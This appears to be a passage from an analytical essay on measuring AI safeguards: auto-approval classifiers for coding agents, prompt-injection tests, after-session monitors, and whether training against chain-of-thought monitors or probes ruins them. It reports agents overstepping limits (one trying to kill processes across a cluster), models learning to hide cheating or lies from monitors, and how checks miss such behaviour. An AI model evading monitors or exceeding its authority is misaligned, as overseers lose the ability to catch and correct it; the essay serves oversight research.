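The results also bear on the 52 overeager actions. The classifier missed six of the commands that people rejected, or about 4%, and 110 of the 910 that people approved, or 12%. It was therefore about three times as likely to miss a command that a person had also missed. If real overeager actions follow the same pattern, a test set of actions that people noticed understates the classifier's miss rate.

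Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid malicious instructions in web pages and other material that the agents would read, and ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With permission checks off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against three Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720. With auto mode on, none succeeded. A fall from two to zero is too small to show that auto mode helped, so the study mostly measured how well the models resisted the attacks on their own.

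With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the safeguards had more attacks to stop. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference isn't due to the reviewer alone.

Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios, which makes the test more convincing. However, the attackers had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks aimed at the newer models might succeed more often. Repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than ten new scenarios would. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about such attacks, wanted more independent confirmation of the result.

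Apollo Research, an AI safety company, described its part in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) as its first outside test of another company's monitor. It inserted attacks into real sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code and where data was going. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

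The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both these held-out attacks and the shared ones, which Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the held-out set also started at 12%, the other two figures imply a new miss rate of about 8% for that set, which is still good evidence of a real improvement. But Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary work.

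The 6.3% and 2.4% figures come from real use in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode.

Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 12. If they flag 190 manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions involve serious harm. If they flag 500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because denials make a session more likely to be flagged, the share is only 2.4%. These percentages match the published ones, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example.

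Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for risky changes to live systems, so manual sessions may involve more dangerous work. To show that auto mode reduces harm in practice, Anthropic would need to compare random samples of all sessions or assign the mode at random.

### Tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what it was allowed to change. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached auto mode's classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. Of the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

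Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. The results do show that a miss rate can cover either the actions a check examines or all the actions an agent takes. Agents can also affect which calls get tested. In *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences, the agent sometimes didn't issue the call the experimenters wanted to test, so auto mode's score covers fewer calls than the other defences' scores.

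Yang and colleagues used the same 128 requests with newer versions of three products.

| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so in this test a denial gave almost no information about whether the agent had exceeded its authority. This was mainly because, for 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that made the action unauthorised. When Yang and colleagues added the rules and resubmitted the same actions, the checks missed 8% to 26% of the unauthorised ones and blocked only 2% or 3% of the authorised ones.

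When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, missed actions fell from ten to one out of 24. They fell because Opus 5.5 refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, not because the model judged the actions better. In a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. A team that counted denials would have seen a sharp increase but could not have told from the count that refusals were the cause.

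The results were also noisy. Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorised actions in three rounds with the original checking model and requests.

### What denials in 10% of sessions show

Anthropic cites the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that auto mode is useful, but the earlier calculation with 26 harmless actions per session showed that false alarms alone could produce that figure. The same 0.4% false positive rate would give a denial in about 5% of sessions with 13 harmless actions, and in 33% of sessions with 100. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to let Claude work for longer, so the share of sessions with a denial should rise as people run longer sessions, even if Claude becomes no more dangerous.

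Given the published error rates, many denials may also be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The classifier blocks about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, so only 17% of denials are correct. Half would be correct if about one action in 200 were dangerous.

Individual cases are better evidence that the check is useful than the 10% figure, which can't show whether a denial prevented serious damage. Anthropic describes a long session in which the classifier blocked Claude's attempts to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and to queue deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

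Gusto's engineers could test the claim properly by reading 100 randomly chosen denials and recording how many were correct and how much time each wrong one wasted.

### How often Auto-review approves, and what happens after a denial

OpenAI introduced its reviewer in Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They illustrate how it works inside the company with 10,000 actions:

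| | Actions |
| :-- | --: |
| Stay inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continues in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stops to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review reduces the number of requests to leave the sandbox that interrupt the user from all 720 to three, which fits OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions.

The 99.1% approval rate measures convenience. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, so the rate is how often it agreed with them. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. If Codex users approve requests as readily as Claude Code users do, some of the approved requests were presumably unsafe.

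Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. But they don't say who judged these solutions acceptable. If the reviewer's approval was enough, a harmful workaround that it missed would count as a successful recovery. And if the original denial was a mistake, the recovery only shows that the agent found a second way to do something harmless.

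Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI measured sensitivity on artificial ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack. It drops to 90.2% when the remaining kinds, such as destructive deletions, are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

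On a harder test made up of whole sessions, the reviewer scored 96.1%, but it got credit for a session if it would have rejected any action in it. If its misses were independent, a reviewer that caught only 28% of harmful actions would score about 96% on sessions with ten harmful actions each. In real use, the first rejection would also change what the agent did next, so the 96.1% score can't predict how much harm would get through.

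### A monitor that reads sessions afterwards

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents without stopping them, as it described in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026). After each session, a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reads the full record, including the agent's private reasoning and all its actions. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

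OpenAI found that its agents were sometimes too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, but found no sign of sabotage or of agents pursuing their own goals. The 99.9% figure measures the monitor's coverage, so it doesn't show how much bad behaviour the monitor recognises. The monitor did flag everything that employees had reported independently, which is some evidence that it recognises bad behaviour, but only in cases that somebody noticed. The 0.1% it doesn't cover comes mainly from unusual or local setups, where agents may behave differently.

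A monitor that only reads sessions can't change what happens in them. Suppose an agent opens a file it shouldn't, later copies it and finally deletes the original. After the session ends, the monitor can record all three actions and judge how serious the episode became. If the monitor could block actions, it might stop the session when the agent opened the file. That would be much better for the file's owner, but the log would contain only one minor incident, and nobody would know whether the agent would have gone further.

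If the monitor blocked single actions and let the agent continue, its count would depend on how often the agent retried, what the agent learned from the reasons given for blocks, and any stopping rule. OpenAI would probably also have to make the monitor less sensitive, because blocking an action by mistake interrupts someone's work.

Blocking would also weaken the comparison with employees' reports. Employees report incidents they run into. If the monitor prevented the incidents it recognised, employees would mostly run into the ones it missed, and its apparent sensitivity would fall even if it had improved.

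OpenAI's after-session figures already include the effects of another check, Auto-review. By April 2026, Auto-review was on for most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company, measured by the amount of text processed. In those sessions, the monitor is checking the work of an agent that may already have had actions denied and been given the reasons. It can still measure how the agent and Auto-review behave together. To measure the agent alone, OpenAI would have to count sessions with denials separately and use only the part of each before the first denial.

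OpenAI has since added a monitor for its long-running model that can stop a session. Keeping the after-session monitor separate would preserve an independent count of what the blocking monitor misses. That count wouldn't show what the agent would have done after a session was stopped, so OpenAI would still need to run tests without blocking, in copies of real environments where the agent can't do damage.

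## Whether a check used in training can still measure the result

Blocking a coding agent affects the rest of one session, whereas training a model on a check's verdicts changes the model itself and therefore affects every later session. The check should then raise fewer flags, but this would happen whether the model had stopped misbehaving altogether or still misbehaved in ways the check doesn't recognise.

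A developer can avoid this by keeping the check out of training and using it only to accept or reject the finished model. In March 2025, Matt MacDermott used a simple example to argue that using a check this way is very different from using it in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, also relies on his example.

### Choosing a model by a test, or training it to pass

In MacDermott's example, a developer has many ideas for training an *aligned* model, one that reliably tries to do what its developers and users want. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The developer trains 1,000 models, each with a different idea.

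| | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Models that pass, if the test only selects | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Models that pass, if training includes the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The bottom row assumes that a misaligned model can easily learn to pass the test without becoming aligned. Any misaligned model that fails needs only a tiny change to pass, and training makes that change because it is much easier than aligning the model. The few aligned models that would have failed also learn to pass. Every model then passes, so passing is no longer evidence of alignment.

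Bayes' rule gives the same results:

- odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

The odds start at 10 to 90, or 1/9. If the test is used only for selection, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which makes them even, a 50% chance. If training includes the test, a pass multiplies the odds by 1, so the chance stays at 10%.

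Only 18% of the models pass, so selecting one that does would take the developer between five and six training runs on average.

The example also assumes favorable numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds from 1/99 to 2/99, which is about a 2% chance of alignment. MacDermott accepts that things look bleak in that case. He was responding to people who think that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop or train against the detector. Discarding the model and trying another idea is a third option, but it requires some good ideas and a decent test.

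Several weak tests could replace one good test. If aligned models were twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass each of seven independent tests, passing all seven would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 56%. But errors tend to overlap between tests, as they do between graders. If each test passed 90% of aligned models, the developer would also need about 118 training runs for every model that passed all seven.

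The calculation also treats the training ideas as independent, though the same people may have come up with all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the second model's chance of being aligned is back to 10%. A developer who keeps trying new ideas will eventually get a pass even if every idea is bad, so a report that a model passed should include how many earlier models failed.

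### The case for using checks in training

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, argues that all training uses imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* agrees, and takes the mostly good behaviour of current models as a sign that training on such stand-ins has worked so far. On this view, developers have to decide which checks to train on and which to keep out of training.

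Training on a test can be the better choice even if the test then stops distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones. Suppose that including MacDermott's test in training makes every model pass but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The first model trained this way has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% for a model selected with the test after five or six training runs. If training on the test raised the share only to 30%, selection would be better.

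Some checks may also be more useful early in training than at the end, because a capable model might easily fool a test that it couldn't have fooled when it was weaker. Using such a test early could steer the model while its values are still forming, whereas a test saved for the end might be almost worthless as a measurement. Early use helps only if those values survive the rest of training, which is far from certain.

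*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out when training against a check reduces the risk of hidden misalignment. It divides the models a developer might end up with into aligned models, misaligned models that the check catches, and misaligned models that it misses. Suppose their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training removes the models that the check catches and does nothing else, the chance of ending up with an aligned model rises to 86%, but the chance of ending up with a misaligned model that the check misses also rises, to 14%.

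To keep that last share from growing, training has to favour aligned models over undetected misaligned ones by a factor of at least:

- 1 + (share of misaligned models caught ÷ share of aligned models)

Here the factor is 1.5. If the shares were 30% aligned, 60% caught and 10% missed, it would be 3. So the more models a check catches, the more cautious a developer should be about training against it. More examples of bad behaviour reveal more precisely what the check can detect, even though they also ought to make training more effective.

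A commenter on that post objected that training against a check also makes it useless for measurement. The reply was that there's little use in seeing the same failure repeatedly when it is frequent and minor. That suggests developers could reasonably train away sloppy work and cheating on tests, but treat catching a model deliberately deceiving them as a reason not to release it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also leans towards this division.

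### Checks that read a model's reasoning

The disagreement is strongest over models that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may find evidence of bad intent that is missing from the finished work.

In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor reading a model's reasoning was very good at catching it cheating on programming tasks. When OpenAI penalised the model during training for reasoning about cheating, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

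The writer Zvi Mowshowitz drew from this the strict rule that developers should train only on the final output, never on the methods used to see how the model produced it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives milder advice in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), saying that developers should, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice".

Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the quality of the check and the training method. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a study in which the research organisation FAR trained models against lie detectors. With one common training method and a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models lied more than 85% of the time after training. They lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or if training kept them close to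 an honest starting point.

Kaufmann and colleagues studied whether rewards for a model's reasoning conflict with rewards for its results. The two conflict if, for example, cheating earns a high score but admitting it in the reasoning earns a penalty. In their experiments, the reasoning became less useful to a monitor when the rewards conflicted. Rewarding a model for reasoning in plain English might not have this effect, because writing clearly rarely stops it from getting the right answer.

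Bronson Schoen, who commented on Nanda's argument, thinks it is essential to have a detector that plays no part in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check its internal activity. A developer who trains on the internal activity has no deeper level left to check. Nanda replied that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that breaking one needn't break the others.

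### Training against one detector and testing the others

Researchers could help settle this disagreement by taking several misbehaviour detectors, training a model against one, and measuring how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other detectors become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests a similar experiment. Researchers could use the 56 models that Anthropic has already built for AuditBench, which have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

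Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested this on a small scale. They trained a small Google model to prefer its less toxic responses, as judged by either a text classifier or one or more *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Afterwards, they tested probes they had kept out of training and new probes fitted to the trained model. The scores measure how reliably a probe ranks toxic responses above acceptable ones (0.5 is chance).

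| Judge used in training | Toxic responses afterwards | Probes kept out of training | New probes |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Toxic responses fell from 23% in every version, and the probes still worked. Surprisingly, they worked worst on the model that had never trained against a probe, so a check may become less reliable even if it is kept out of training. But Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy, and toxicity is easy to see in the output without a probe.

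*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested larger models and more serious behaviour. When the probes stayed fixed during training, the models learned to satisfy them completely but still helped with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the models changed, harmful answers became much rarer. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, one model's score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

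Nanda had guessed that updating probes during training would work better than leaving them fixed, but worried that it would produce models that no probe could read. Updating did work better in these experiments, and new probes could still read the resulting models. They scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99.

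Those scores come from example texts that the researchers had already labelled. They show that a model's internal activity still differs between harmful and harmless text, but not how many of the model's own remaining harmful answers a probe would detect. The training also had side effects that the probes didn't measure. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others often produced garbled text.

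In both studies, the detectors used for training and testing were mostly of the same kind. An Anthropic experiment that rewarded a model for hiding flaws in code from a monitor comes closer to testing different kinds. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which describes the experiment, concludes that a check on the finished code could still be effective after training against a monitor of the reasoning. No published study appears to have run the full experiment, with several kinds of detector and models that hide their behaviour.

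### OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning of several recent models. It found the error using a system it had built to search past training runs for it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's account, which the company shared with Redwood before publishing it.

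The error occurred in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good work. Language models grade many of the attempts. Some of these graders could see the model's reasoning as well as its work, so bad reasoning might have lowered the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

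1. It compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference.
2. It tracked how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, and found that this stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and found no effect. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
3. It described experiments on grading reasoning, all but one of which had more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties of the reasoning that it measured didn't change.

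The second test used a score defined in *Monitoring Monitorability* as the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and correctly passes 95% of acceptable behaviour scores 0.855, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining concern was that there might be rare effects that OpenAI's tests would miss.

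A model might learn to stop mentioning a wish for power even if the grader penalized it too rarely for OpenAI's comparison to detect. Suppose the model mentioned the wish in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ, so the comparison wouldn't reveal such a small effect. The monitorability score would also hardly change.

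That would affect about 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's figure is ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Redwood roughly estimates that a training run uses ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, so the same share would be 150 million tokens. Redwood argues more broadly that a tiny share of such a run may exceed all the training in most published experiments, so those experiments can't rule out the effect.

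Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The check would remain as useful for catching bad actions but be less useful for identifying the model's goals.

The verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI, which did not publish all of its supporting evidence. Redwood wrote that the account would not convince someone who assumed the company had reported selectively.

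Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. So even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell whether a check had stayed out of training.

### When a reserved check gets worse anyway

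Training can make a monitor unreliable even if the developer keeps the monitor's verdicts out of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding a model for safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies training that rewards the wrong behaviour as another cause.

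More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning. The article expresses doubt that greater capability explains the whole drop. Under either explanation, a record of what the training included would not have shown how well the monitor still worked.

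### Evidence that a check has kept its value

The most direct evidence of whether a check can still measure failures after training is the share of the remaining failures that it detects. Measuring this share requires identifying those failures without using the check.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studies a customer-support model that researchers had trained to deny product defects and to hide signs of this in its reasoning. The researchers knew which products had defects, so they could identify false denials without the monitor. Further training made the model more honest and its reasoning more revealing.

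| Share of test runs with a defective product | Before | After |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Model denies the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denies it, and the monitor catches this | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| Denies it, and the monitor misses this | 33.6% | 1.7% |

The share of runs in which the monitor caught a denial barely changed, because the model lied less while the monitor's sensitivity rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. A team that counted only correct flags would have seen no improvement, even though undetected lies had almost disappeared.

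If training removes most failures, too few may remain to measure how well the check works. A check that catches nine of ten remaining failures could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. In another version of the customer-support training, the model stopped lying on the test, so the monitor had nothing to catch. When failures are this scarce, researchers have to provoke them or test the check on a similar model deliberately trained to misbehave.

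The test should also use the threshold that the check uses in practice. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training against a probe lowers its scores for toxic and acceptable responses alike. The probe can then still rank toxic responses above acceptable ones, but fewer toxic responses reach the old threshold. Lowering the threshold restores much of the accuracy, but someone has to notice that it needs to change.

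A single measurement partway through training can also mislead. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), training against a fixed monitor reduced deception at first, but deception later rose sharply. It stayed low when the researchers kept updating the monitor.

Good results on other tests show that a model has improved, but not that the check used to train it is still reliable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that improved models' scores on several safety benchmarks. The improvements carried over to a benchmark kept out of training and to audits with longer conversations. This is good evidence that the models hadn't merely learned the benchmarks used in training, but it doesn't establish that those benchmarks would still detect the remaining failures.

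Outsiders can rarely check any of this for the largest models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five things that developers should report, including the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor and how much the monitor improves when it sees the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five, but no single company has. Most of the results also come from private tests. OpenAI has released some of its tests, described in Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, but outsiders can't repeat the company's measurements without access to a model's original reasoning.
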